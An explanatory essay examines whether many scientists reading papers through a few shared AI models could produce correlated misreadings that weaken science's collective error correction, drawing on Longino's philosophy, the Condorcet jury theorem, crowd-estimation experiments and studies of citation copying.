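# Correlated errors from a few dominant AI models in collective scientific understanding

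## How does science correct misreadings, and why might shared AI models change that?

Errors are correlated when people tend to make the same mistakes. This has become a pressing concern for science because many researchers now learn what papers contain from large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce writing on request. A few companies supply most of the models in everyday use, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). If one of these models misdescribes a study, it may do so in much the same way for everyone who asks. How much harm this does depends on how scientists currently catch such errors.

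Suppose a hospital gives a new blood-pressure drug to forty men over sixty-five with kidney disease, and their blood pressure falls. Two years later, a review article cites the trial as evidence that the drug lowers blood pressure in people with hypertension. That may be true, but a trial of elderly men with kidney disease cannot show it for women, younger people or anyone with healthy kidneys. The reviewer has made a misreading, meaning an account of a study that the study does not support. This one is an overgeneralization because its conclusion is broader than that of the text it summarizes.

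Several people could catch the misreading. A kidney specialist who referees the review might remember who took part in the trial and ask for a narrower claim. A doctoral student might follow the citation to the original paper, read the paragraph on recruitment, and write a critical letter to the journal. A clinic that treats mostly younger women might repeat the trial, see no effect, and go back to find out why. Review, re-reading, criticism and replication together make up collective error correction, in which other people find and remove errors that the person who made them missed.

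Each of these checks needs someone who does not already share the error. A referee who also believes that the trial covered hypertension in general will see nothing wrong with the sentence and pass it. A student who checks the claim against a second review, whose author copied it from the first, will be falsely reassured. Replication is a partial exception, because the blood pressure of new patients does not depend on what anyone believes about the original patients. But researchers still have to choose the patients and interpret the result. A team that again recruits elderly men with kidney disease will probably get the original result and leave the broad reading unchallenged. A team that finds no effect in young women may blame its own dosing if every colleague it consults is sure that the drug works in everyone.

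### Objectivity as something a community achieves

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), explains why other people have to do the checking. Scientists always need background assumptions to decide what data are evidence for. A table of correlations, for instance, supports a claim about causes only when combined with such assumptions, and two scientists with different assumptions can take the same table as evidence for different hypotheses. In the drug trial, the assumption is that elderly men with kidney disease respond as other people do. People seldom notice that they are making such assumptions. Longino first argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that critical exchange among scientists with different points of view keeps these assumptions in check. On this account, objectivity is a social achievement that even a careful scientist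 cannot reach alone.

Not every exchange will do. Longino names four features that a community needs:

- It has publicly recognized forums for criticizing evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
- It takes criticism up, so that its beliefs change over time in response.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to, and these standards are themselves open to criticism.
- It has equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from a dialogue among all relevant perspectives and not from power or exclusion. This does not oblige anyone to give every individual the same weight on every matter.

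All four are meant to make exchanges work as "genuine and mutual checks" rather than "simply preserve and distribute one subjectivity over all others", in Longino's words. Longino was writing about people, decades before chatbots, but the second phrase closely describes the present concern. Ten members of a journal club who have all read the same summary of the drug trial have a forum, standards, and perhaps a willingness to change their minds, but none of them is positioned to object. In Longino's account, criticism depends on differences among the critics. The account is philosophical and doesn't estimate how often criticism succeeds.

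Suppose the ten readers had each read the trial report themselves. One misremembers the dose, another thinks the trial lasted a year when it lasted a month, and a third overlooks the kidney disease. When they compare notes, the other nine can correct each of these mistakes. The part of a reader's error that is unrelated to other readers' errors is called idiosyncratic error, and it tends to show up as disagreement. Now suppose that all ten asked the same language model and got a summary that left out the kidney disease. They now have a shared bias, which is an error the whole group makes in the same direction. When they compare notes, they agree, and most people take agreement as a reason to stop checking. Idiosyncratic errors largely cancel in a large enough group, but adding more readers who share a bias does not remove it.

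Human readers also share biases, because they use the same textbooks and press releases and copy one another's citations. With AI models, a single source may have a wider reach than before. How wide depends on the prevalence of model-mediated reading, which means learning what a paper or a literature says from a model's summary, answer or review.

### How much scientists read through models

The largest usage figures come from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counted roughly 1.3 million people a week using ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, who sent almost 8.4 million messages. The report also cites a UNESCO figure that about 0.1 percent of the world's population identifies as scientists, which would be some eight million people. The 1.3 million include students and engineers, so dividing one number by the other would not give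 the share of scientists who use ChatGPT this way.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (November 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Reading and learning made up 28% and writing and communication 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. These figures don't show how much of their reading scientists do through ChatGPT. Someone who reads twenty papers in full and asks the model about one more could have the same profile as someone who no longer opens papers at all.

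Liao and colleagues also found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision of an answer after about one-third of requests, and more often when the request called for greater scientific expertise. This figure could overstate or understate how vigilant scientists are. It excludes scientists who check the original paper without telling the model, and it includes requests that only ask for better wording. A follow-up question also goes back to the same model, so it does not bring in an independent reader. If the model left the kidney disease out of its first summary, asking again may or may not restore it.

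The scientists in the sample had applied to join a plan that gives academics free access to ChatGPT's advanced models. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications in the first wave and a lottery among eligible applicants for the first 10,000 seats. A lottery can make the cohort representative of the applicants, but not of scientists who never applied. The study compares seven fields, from biology to physics, but not medicine or psychology, although misread patient samples are primarily a medical problem. As 许 (2026) noted in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper, software sorted the messages and no one on the research team read them. This protected the scientists' privacy but meant that the team couldn't check the categories by hand.

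In a Google study, *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of over 600 scientists with a sample of 15 million Gemini interactions, from which they selected the scientific work. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists reported using "some form of AI" every day. That included specialized scientific models, which respondents used about as much as coding assistants, so daily AI use doesn't necessarily mean reading through a language model every day. The survey data are self-reported, and the interaction data cover only people who use Gemini.

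OpenAI and Google sell the tools they studied. The OpenAI study's three authors all work for OpenAI or are under contract to it, and most of the Google paper's authors have a Google affiliation. *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), from Anthropic, a third seller, is a similar analysis of the company's own product, based on 207,000 research sessions. Such firms have an interest in showing that use is wide and productive, and outsiders have no logs of their own to compare. Some of the findings conflict with that interest. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists spend substantial time verifying AI output and describe a tilt toward safer questions. 许 reports that about 45% of the 251 scientists OpenAI surveyed said time spent checking or correcting answers limits the tool's value.

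These studies make it safe to say that many scientists routinely use AI models to read research, at least among those who like the technology. The studies don't give the fraction of all scientific reading that now passes through a model, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### The worry about monocultures

Well before these figures appeared, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett gave the concern its best-known form in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), a perspective article in *Nature*. They compared the risk to that of planting a single crop, which is efficient but lets one pest destroy the whole field. They argued that the efficiency of AI tools could similarly produce scientific monocultures, of which they distinguished two kinds.

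A monoculture of knowing arises when one approach to asking and answering questions crowds out the others. Social science has a precedent that did not involve AI. When online studies became popular, researchers relied more on questionnaires in which people describe themselves, which are easy to put online, and less on measures of actual behaviour. AI tools are suited to questions that can be put in numbers and answered by prediction, so research may drift toward those. Scientists would then be prone to an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which they believe they are exploring all testable hypotheses but are exploring only those that AI tools can test.

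A monoculture of knowers arises when one standpoint replaces many. Every AI tool reflects the standpoints of its training data and developers, but users may assume it has none. Messeri and Crockett compare this to the long period when scientists were so demographically alike that they mistook their shared outlook for a neutral view. The mistake became visible only after other kinds of people entered the profession.

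Most of this argument concerns which questions scientists ask, but part of it applies to misreadings. Two of the roles that Messeri and Crockett found scientists imagining for AI are the "Oracle", which summarizes the literature, and the "Arbiter", which judges manuscripts. If a community uses the same model for both roles, that model both produces the account of the literature and checks it. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study already used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to 许, who presents the finding as a concern about peer review. Messeri and Crockett told Scientific American that a fault in a system everyone uses can have widespread effects, whereas many kinds of minds working on a problem are more likely to spot a false assumption.

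*Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* is even closer to the case of the drug trial. It acknowledges that funding and prestige shaped what scientists noticed long before AI, but says the new danger comes from using AI to search and summarize. Summaries can settle on a default framing, rely on prestigious sources, and leave out uncertainty and "boundary conditions", the limits within which a finding holds, such as "men over sixty-five with kidney disease".

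These are arguments about what could happen, and the large-scale evidence so far is indirect. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared research that uses AI with research that does not. Across 41.3 million papers, AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% contraction in the topics studied and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. The fall in engagement is more relevant to error correction because it reflects fewer interactions among papers that cite the same earlier work, and those papers are where one reader is most likely to notice that another has misread it. But the study counts many sorts of AI tools, not just models that summarize papers, and Hao and colleagues say that they cannot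 fully identify cause and effect.

### What has to hold for harm to follow

The monoculture argument does not imply that harm is inevitable, and Messeri and Crockett do not oppose all use of AI in research. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research communities that take advice from an AI system. They found that the outcome depended on the design of the system, the structure of the problem and the habits of the community. Four conditions must all hold before misreadings by shared models do damage that a community of human readers would have avoided.

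Shared models weaken correction only if they err systematically, for example by regularly turning "these patients" into "patients". If a model failed to mention the patients' kidney disease in one summary in fifty, at random, most of its users would have the right account and could correct the rest. More sophisticated models could reduce misreadings, because a model that reports a trial correctly passes on no error, however many people use it. Messeri and Crockett maintain that such models cannot cure illusions of understanding, which may be right, but the claim is too strong for misreadings.

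For shared AI models to weaken this correction, they must also make the same mistakes. That is automatically true if everyone uses one model. If readers are split among ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, we would need to test whether the three leave out the same things. If they don't, somebody might notice that two summaries disagree and go back to the paper.

For a model's error to spread, readers must accept it. A kidney specialist may quickly see that a summary is too broad, but a reader from another field probably won't. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, when it was harder, or when their workload was heavy. Keeping up with a scientific literature fits these conditions fairly well.

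Finally, the overbroad sentence about the drug has to get past the referee, the student who follows the citation and the clinic that tries the treatment on other patients. If the referee asks a model whether the sentence is fair, and the student asks a model what the trial found, these three checks may in practice be closer to one. Either of them can still catch the misreading by opening the original report and reading who was in the trial, even if every model in use has got it wrong.

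## Why do independent errors cancel while shared errors do not?

The more error that several checks made with the same model share, the closer they come to being a single check, and there is a standard way to calculate how close. The calculation is easiest when the answers are numbers, so suppose that everyone who reads about the blood-pressure drug estimates what percentage of people with hypertension it would help. Readers who don't know that the patients all had kidney disease will tend to guess too high, while those who misremember the dose could guess too high or too low.

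### What averaging removes and what it leaves

We can model each reader's estimate as the true percentage plus a bias, b, that all readers share and an individual error that averages zero across readers. The individual errors have a typical size of σ, their standard deviation, and their variance is σ².

Now average the estimates of n readers. Every estimate contains b, so the average contains b as well, at full size. The idiosyncratic errors are a mix of positive and negative numbers, which partly cancel when added up. If they are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, or nσ². Turning the sum into an average means dividing by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves σ²/n. The expected squared error of the group's average is therefore:

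b² + σ²/n

Averaging over more readers shrinks the idiosyncratic error but leaves the shared error, b, unchanged. With a hundred readers, the idiosyncratic error in the average is typically a tenth of what it is for one reader. Steyvers and Miller (2014) draw the same distinction for human judgment, where uncorrelated errors should average out but standard averaging cannot remove systematic biases.

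Many errors are neither common to everyone nor entirely one's own. Half of the readers may have seen the same press release, for example. The error correlation, rho, measures how far two readers err on the same items in the same way. It is 0 if one reader's error gives no clue to another's and 1 if their errors always match. When errors are correlated, the variance of the sum includes an extra rho × σ² for each of the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one reader with another. Dividing by n² as before gives the variance of the average:

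σ² × (rho + (1 − rho)/n)

As the group grows, the part divided by n fades away and rho × σ² remains. Comparing this with σ²/n for independent readers gives the effective number of readers, which is how many fully independent readers would be as informative as the correlated group:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × rho)

However large n becomes, this number can never exceed 1/rho.

| Error correlation (rho) | 10 readers | 100 readers | 1,000 readers | Upper limit |
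|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Two colleagues comparing notes on a handful of papers would probably never notice a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, yet at that level a thousand readers count for fewer than ten independent ones. If readers are divided among several language models, the correlation between their errors will depend partly on how similar the models' errors are.

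Shared bias and error correlation overlap, so it is easy to count the same error twice. On a single trial, an error that every reader makes is a fixed bias. Over many trials, a shared error that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low appears as a correlation between readers. But an error that always goes the same way, such as routinely leaving out the limits on who took part, adds to b² every time without changing the effective number of readers. A group with a large effective number could therefore still be wrong.

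### Better readers, worse group

Suppose 1,000 people read the trial report unaided. As a group they lean one percentage point too high, and their individual estimates scatter by ten points around that. A typical reader is off by √(1² + 10²), or about 10 points. The group's average is off by √(1² + 10²/1,000), or about 1.05 points.

Now suppose they all read the same model's summary instead. The summary is clear and short, so they misremember less and their scatter drops to three points. But it leaves out the kidney disease, which raises their shared bias to three points. A typical reader is now off by about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), and the group's average is off by about 3.

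These made-up numbers show how a tool can more than halve each reader's error while nearly tripling the group's. Individual readers therefore have no reason to give it up. With these figures, using the model improves the average for groups of up to eleven readers and worsens it for larger groups. The same summary might therefore help a laboratory's weekly meeting and set back its whole field. If the model had the same one-point bias as the unaided readers, it would improve the average at every group size, because it would reduce the scatter without adding bias.

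This trade-off is explicit in an identity that the social scientist Scott Page named the "diversity prediction theorem." Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) state in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* that the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the group's diversity, meaning the variance of its members' estimates.

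Say the true figure is 50% and three readers guess 40%, 55% and 70%. Their average guess is 55%, which has a squared error of 25. Their individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. Their guesses lie 15, 0 and 15 points from the group's average, so their diversity, the average of those distances squared, is 150. The group's squared error is the average individual squared error minus the diversity, or 175 − 150 = 25.

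This is arithmetic and holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the readers are independent. Individual accuracy alone is therefore a poor test of a tool that many people use. If all three readers adopted a model's answer of 62, their average squared error would fall from 175 to 144, but the group's squared error would rise from 25 to 144 because no diversity would be left to subtract. More diversity does not always make a group more accurate, however, since a few wild guesses would raise both diversity and individual error.

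### Majorities and the Condorcet jury theorem

Some questions about a paper, such as whether the trial supports giving the drug to young women, have only two possible answers. For these questions, a majority vote is the natural counterpart of an average. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result about such votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its modern form, which assumes that each voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

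Voters like these resemble tosses of a coin biased toward the truth. If the coin comes up "correct" 60% of the time, most of three tosses can easily be wrong, but over many tosses the share of correct ones will settle near 60%, which is a majority. So if each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, among 11 about 75%, and among 101 about 98%.

If all 101 readers instead defer to a model that is right 80% of the time, they all cast the same vote, so the majority is also right 80% of the time. Each reader's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the group's falls from 98% to 80%. A majority vote of only seventeen independent readers at 60% would be slightly more accurate than the model.

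The comparison reverses on a misleading question. For example, the abstract might mention only "patients with hypertension" while the kidney disease appears in a table on page six, so that each reader has only a 45% chance of being right. An independent majority of 101 is then right only about 16% of the time, which is worse than a single reader chosen at random, and adding readers lowers that chance further. If the model is still right 80% of the time on questions like this, everyone would do better to defer to it. But that is far from certain, since a model with a good overall record might fail on exactly the papers whose abstracts mislead people.

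Real voters are seldom fully independent. Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1992) allows for correlation between voters and shows that Condorcet's optimistic conclusion about majorities still holds if the average correlation between pairs of voters is small enough.

The correlation between readers may have to be very small for their errors to cancel. In one classic model, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each voter copies the judgment of an "opinion leader" with some probability. Suppose the leader is a language model that is right 80% of the time, and each of the 101 readers copies it three times in ten and otherwise reads the paper, with the usual 60% accuracy. When the language model is wrong, each reader is right only 42% of the time, and the majority is nearly always wrong too. Overall, the majority is right about 81%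 of the time, hardly better than if everyone always copied the language model, even though most readers still read the paper for themselves and the correlation between any two of them being right is only about 0.06. A voting rule could give less weight to people who share a source, but someone would first have to know who they are.

### Shared causes without contact

Readers' errors can be correlated even if they never meet or copy anyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of a team of doctors who must decide whether a woman is pregnant. They run a test, which gives a rare false negative. Even if each doctor reasons carefully and in private, all of them will probably be wrong. Adding more doctors probably wouldn't correct the error, because they would be interpreting the same test.

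The test result is what Dietrich and Spiekermann call a common cause of the doctors' opinions. Condorcet's theorem usually assumes that the correct answer is the only common cause, so someone who already knows the answer can't use one voter's opinion to better predict another's. That assumption fails when voters share anything else that affects their judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples include misleading witnesses and sunny weather that puts a whole jury in a lenient mood. A summary that leaves out the kidney disease would have the same effect as the faulty test, though its readers could still open the trial report.

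Dietrich and Spiekermann instead assume that votes are independent only once the correct answer and all the common causes are fixed. This assumption is much easier to defend, but it means that voters can no longer be right more often than wrong on every question, because some questions come with misleading evidence. They call these questions hard and the rest easy. In their simplest version, each voter is right with some probability above one half, say 60%, on easy questions, and is wrong with that same probability on hard ones. As the group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the proportion of questions that are easy, rather than certainty.

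The figure of 98% for 101 independent readers applies only if no question is hard. If one question in five is hard, the same readers are right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the model they beat in the earlier comparison. Whether a community loses accuracy by relying on a good model therefore depends heavily on how often its members would all have been misled anyway.

Larger groups may still do better than smaller ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem in which large crowds "are fallible but better than small groups". But their later paper points out that even this can fail if the easy questions are not exactly as easy as the hard ones are hard. For example, if readers are right 90% of the time on the easy 60% of questions and 45% of the time on the rest, one reader is right 72% of the time overall, but a very large majority is right only 60%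 of the time. The majority gains little on the easy questions, because a single reader already gets most of them right, and it is almost always wrong on the hard ones, which a single reader gets right nearly half the time.

### What happened when researchers tested crowds

Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students at ETH Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve, six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times, and earned money for coming close. On two questions they learned nothing about anyone else's answers. On another two they saw the group's average after each round, and on the last two they saw every member's answers.

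The students' first guesses, made before they saw anyone else's, already shared a good deal of bias. Because the guesses differed by orders of magnitude, Lorenz and colleagues averaged them with the geometric mean, which keeps a few huge guesses from dominating. This average was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. For the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, for instance, it was 338 kilometres, when the true length is 734. Some individual errors did cancel, since on the logarithmic scale the average was closer to the truth than the individual guess in 77% of cases. But averaging the guesses of 144 people did not remove their shared tendency to guess low.

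When students could see other people's answers, their own answers became more alike, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so a range wide enough to include it had to take in, on average, about one more person at each end. The students also became more confident than those who had worked alone. This combination of narrower opinion and greater confidence is worrying for a research community.

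The experiment is weaker evidence against social influence than its title suggests. The group's average did not get worse, and it improved slightly when students saw the average of the previous round. By Page's identity, if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, individual error must have fallen. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) cites a reanalysis that confirms this, and argues that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group. The groups did lose disagreement, which might have warned an outsider that the answer was uncertain. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the same danger in crowds that start out biased, where influence concentrates people's estimates around the wrong value and they can look like a consensus.

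People in a crowd can also share a bias without getting it from one another. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had football fans wager more than $20,000 on NFL games over a season. The fans bet against point spreads, which are handicaps that the favourite must overcome for a bet on it to pay. These spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, but the crowd still bet on favourites more often than underdogs, even when warned about the disadvantage. The bias grew over the season, despite the fans' experience of wins and losses. It disappeared when the crowd instead estimated how many points would separate the teams, so it depended on how the researchers put the question. Adding more fans of the same kind would not have removed it.

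Influence can make a group more accurate. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published the best-known evidence in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online for estimation tasks, such as guessing the calories in a plate of food from a photograph. Some participants were placed in networks of forty, where they answered once on their own and then twice more, each time after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. Everyone in a decentralized network had the same number of connections, while one member of each centralized network had far more than the rest. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

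Group estimates in the decentralized networks became more accurate. Becker explains that people who were closer to the truth changed their answers less after seeing others' answers, so the average gradually moved toward theirs. In the centralized networks, the person at the centre dominated, and the group was as likely to get worse as to get better. Even without a dominant member, the benefit may not be reliable. When Becker repeated the exercise with financial forecasts, individuals improved but the group's average did not noticeably change.

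A model that everyone consults is more like the person at the centre of these networks than one of many neighbours. The comparison is imperfect because that person was just another participant, while a language model may draw on far more information about a topic than most of its users have. Whether the model helps the group depends on whether its answer is closer to the truth than the average the group would have reached without it.

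Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats centralization as the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of influence depends on both network structure and how people's estimates are distributed before they see anyone else's. This fits the Zurich results, where most guesses were too low and a few were enormous. Those few guesses inflated the ordinary average, so showing it to students happened to push them in the right direction.

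### Why science is not a poll

A few scientific institutions work roughly like the models above. Grant panels add up scores, guideline committees vote, and editors weigh the opinions of two or three referees. Averages and majorities describe most of the rest of science poorly. Researchers don't settle what a trial found by averaging its readers' guesses, because a reader who is right can show the others why.

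Suppose 99 readers think the drug trial covered hypertension in general, and one student opens the report and finds the paragraph about kidney disease. The student would lose a vote 99 to one, but in a working research community the student quotes the paragraph, the others look it up, and the matter is settled. The group therefore needs only one reader to notice the problem. If each of 100 readers independently has a 5% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%, even though a majority vote would almost certainly be wrong.

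This makes the misleading question far less of a threat. When each reader is only 45% likely to be right, the majority is usually wrong, but some of the 101 will almost certainly have seen the table on page six and can tell the others. Shared sources, however, become more of a threat. If all 100 readers rely on a summary that leaves out the kidney disease, nobody can notice the disease until somebody opens the report. If ten of them open it and each has the same 5% chance of noticing the disease, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

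A single good objection works only if others recognize it as good. Scientists can easily look up who took part in a trial, but they have to judge whether elderly men with kidney disease respond to the drug as other people do. On such matters, they often fall back on what most of their colleagues believe. The football fans knew that the spreads disadvantaged favourites but still bet on them.

When people explain their reasons to each other, their opinions become more alike and so seem less independent, but each person also learns of the others' sources and has more evidence to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that discussion usually improves judgment for this reason, although it can also spread bad evidence, and that groups gain more from it if their members started out with different information. A journal club whose members have each read different papers on the drug has far more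 to exchange than one whose members have all read the same summary.

Scientists can also gather new evidence, which jurors normally can't. If every doctor ran a separate pregnancy test, each would contribute information as well as an opinion, and a large enough majority might be nearly certain to be right. Even then, something about the patient's body could bias every test in the same way.

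## How independent are human misreadings of research?

Shared AI models can only take away independence that human readers already have. Citations are a good way to find out how much they have, because a scientist who cites a paper to support a claim leaves a written record of what they think it found. Anyone can compare that record with the paper.

### How often scientists misdescribe what they cite

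Researchers who study citation accuracy call any claim with a reference attached a "quotation", even if it uses none of the source's words. A quotation error is a claim that the cited source does not support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked a total of 32,074 quotations in medical writing. It estimates that 16.9% of quotations are incorrect and that 8.0% contain major errors, which seriously misrepresent the source. In one major error, a writer claimed that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the disorder. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

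Some of these errors are secondary quotations rather than misreadings. In a secondary quotation, the writer cites a review that mentions the finding instead of the study that produced it. The claim may still be accurate, but the writer may have relied on someone else's account.

Error rates varied so much that Baethge and Jergas expect another study to find anything from 5% to 46%. They saw no improvement since the 1980s, including in the past decade. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gave a higher estimate of 25.4%, but the drop since then comes from a change in how they count quotations. When they applied the new method to the older studies, they got 17.0%.

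Checkers from outside a field might be too strict or miss subtle errors, so it helps to ask the people who wrote the cited papers. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, had 2,648 authors each judge a real citation of their own work. Respondents rated 16.6% of the citations inaccurate, with no significant difference across disciplines. Both this figure and the medical one, which came from a very different method, are about one in six, though the match may be partly luck because such estimates vary so much. Authors are the people best placed to correct misreadings of their work, but only 11.3% of respondents said they had taken action after coming across an inaccurate citation.

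An error rate doesn't show whether people are making the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each receive a hundred citations, and 170 of the thousand citations are wrong. The errors might be spread evenly, with seventeen assorted mistakes about each paper, so a reader who compared a few accounts would usually find a correct one. Or all hundred citations of one paper might make the same mistake, and seventy citations of another might be wrong. The error rate is 17% in both cases, but in the second, a reader who compared accounts of the paper that everyone got wrong would find no disagreement.

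Baethge and Jergas's data can't distinguish these cases, because they excluded studies that followed the citations of a single paper. The exclusion was reasonable, since researchers may choose such a paper because something went wrong in how it was cited. But finding out whether errors match requires looking at many citations of the same work.

### What repeated misprints reveal

Simkin and Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a way to test whether scientists' errors are independent without judging how well anyone had understood a paper. Their paper, *Read before you cite!*, examined misprints in references to a famous 1973 physics paper, which had about 4,300 citations by late 2002. Of these, 196 gave a wrong volume, page or year. A string of digits can be mistyped in many ways, so few of the misprints would have matched if everyone had typed the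 reference from the original. But there were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times.

Dividing the number of distinct misprints by the total gives 45/196, or 23%, as a rough estimate of the share of citers who went to the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) explain why this works in *Theory of citing*. The 45 distinct misprints were copied 151 times, or about 3.4 times each. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so correct references should be copied at the same rate. Each reference taken from the original therefore accounts for about 4.4 citations, including itself, so the share is 1/4.4, or 23%. Allowing for copying mistakes and the growth of the literature lowers the estimate to between 17% and 22%, hence their headline figure of about 20%.

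Simkin and Roychowdhury extended the work to twelve well-known physics papers in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*. The simple ratio ranged from 12% to 58%. They then simulated a process in which each new citer finds the paper through someone else's reference list and either consults the original or copies the reference, sometimes adding a misprint. The simulations fitted the twelve papers best when about 18% of citers consulted the original, and the true share was probably below 34%. They concluded that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other reference lists.

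This range applies to celebrated papers, because only those have enough misprinted citations to count. People are more likely to come across a less-cited paper directly. Simkin and Roychowdhury adjusted for this using citation data for the journal *Physical Review D*, and their estimate of the share of citers who had consulted the original rose to about a third.

The title *Read before you cite!* implies that people who copy references haven't read the papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury acknowledge that they cannot prove this. A physicist might read a paper carefully and, years later, paste the reference from a colleague's bibliography. Their definition of a "reader" can also overcount, because it includes anyone who took the reference from a trusted database, even someone who never opened the paper. One good argument for their view is that anyone who tried to find the paper using a wrong page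 number would probably have noticed the mistake and not repeated it, but this doesn't apply to people who already had a copy.

The repeats have other possible explanations. Some authors repeated their own misprints, and counting those only once raises the simple ratio from 23% to 29%. Of 88 misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury checked against the printed articles, 16 were errors in the citation database. Some slips are easier to make than others, but even if one misprint in fifty took the same form by chance, that form would appear about four times among the 196 misprints, and one form appeared 78 times. The repeats are therefore strong evidence that scientists copy references, but much weaker evidence that they don't read the papers.

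Researchers sometimes copy a claim about a source along with the reference, so one misreading can spread to later papers. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a case in which two sociologists introduced three distortions when quoting a passage from a book by the philosopher Ortega y Gasset. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions.

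Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) studied this on a larger scale in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*. They used software to pair about 13 million citing sentences with the closest matching claim in the cited paper, and scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). A low score can mean a difference in emphasis rather than a misreading. They then looked at authors who cited both an original paper and an intermediary paper that also cited the original. When the intermediary described the original less faithfully, so did the later authors. They call this a "telephone effect", after the party game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed on. They also found that authors were less faithful to papers that were older, from other fields or behind a paywall, so human errors cluster around certain papers even without copying.

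### How three errors spread

Case studies that trace one claim or paper through the literature show how far copying can go. Researchers chose these cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases don't show how common such copying is.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that addressed the claim and the 675 citations between them.

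Ten of the papers reported the main experimental data. Four of these, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim and received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients between them and found no affected fibres in 28 of them, and five or fewer in each of the rest. A typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Nobody published a rebuttal of the data against the claim, and most authors didn't mention them.

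Most authors may not have known about the critical studies. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next. Of about 220,000 supportive paths, 95% ran through four review articles by one research group, none of which contained new data. These reviews acted much like the dominant member of a centralized network. Some authors also misreported what studies had found. In one critical study, three of five patients had none of the protein and the other two had only a few affected fibres, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Ten years later, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths.

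None of this requires dishonesty. Greenberg suggests that authors gain from repeating a prevailing view, because negative results are hard to publish and funders want a strong hypothesis grounded in the existing literature. Eight of the nine funded grant proposals that Greenberg examined ignored critical data or presented a claim as better established than it was. Forgetting can have the same effect. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, Dorothy Bishop recalls spending a year or two giving talks on the genetics of language problems without mentioning a twin study that contradicted the others, even though she had worked with its authors. If people forget results that contradict their views, many who share a view will forget the same results.

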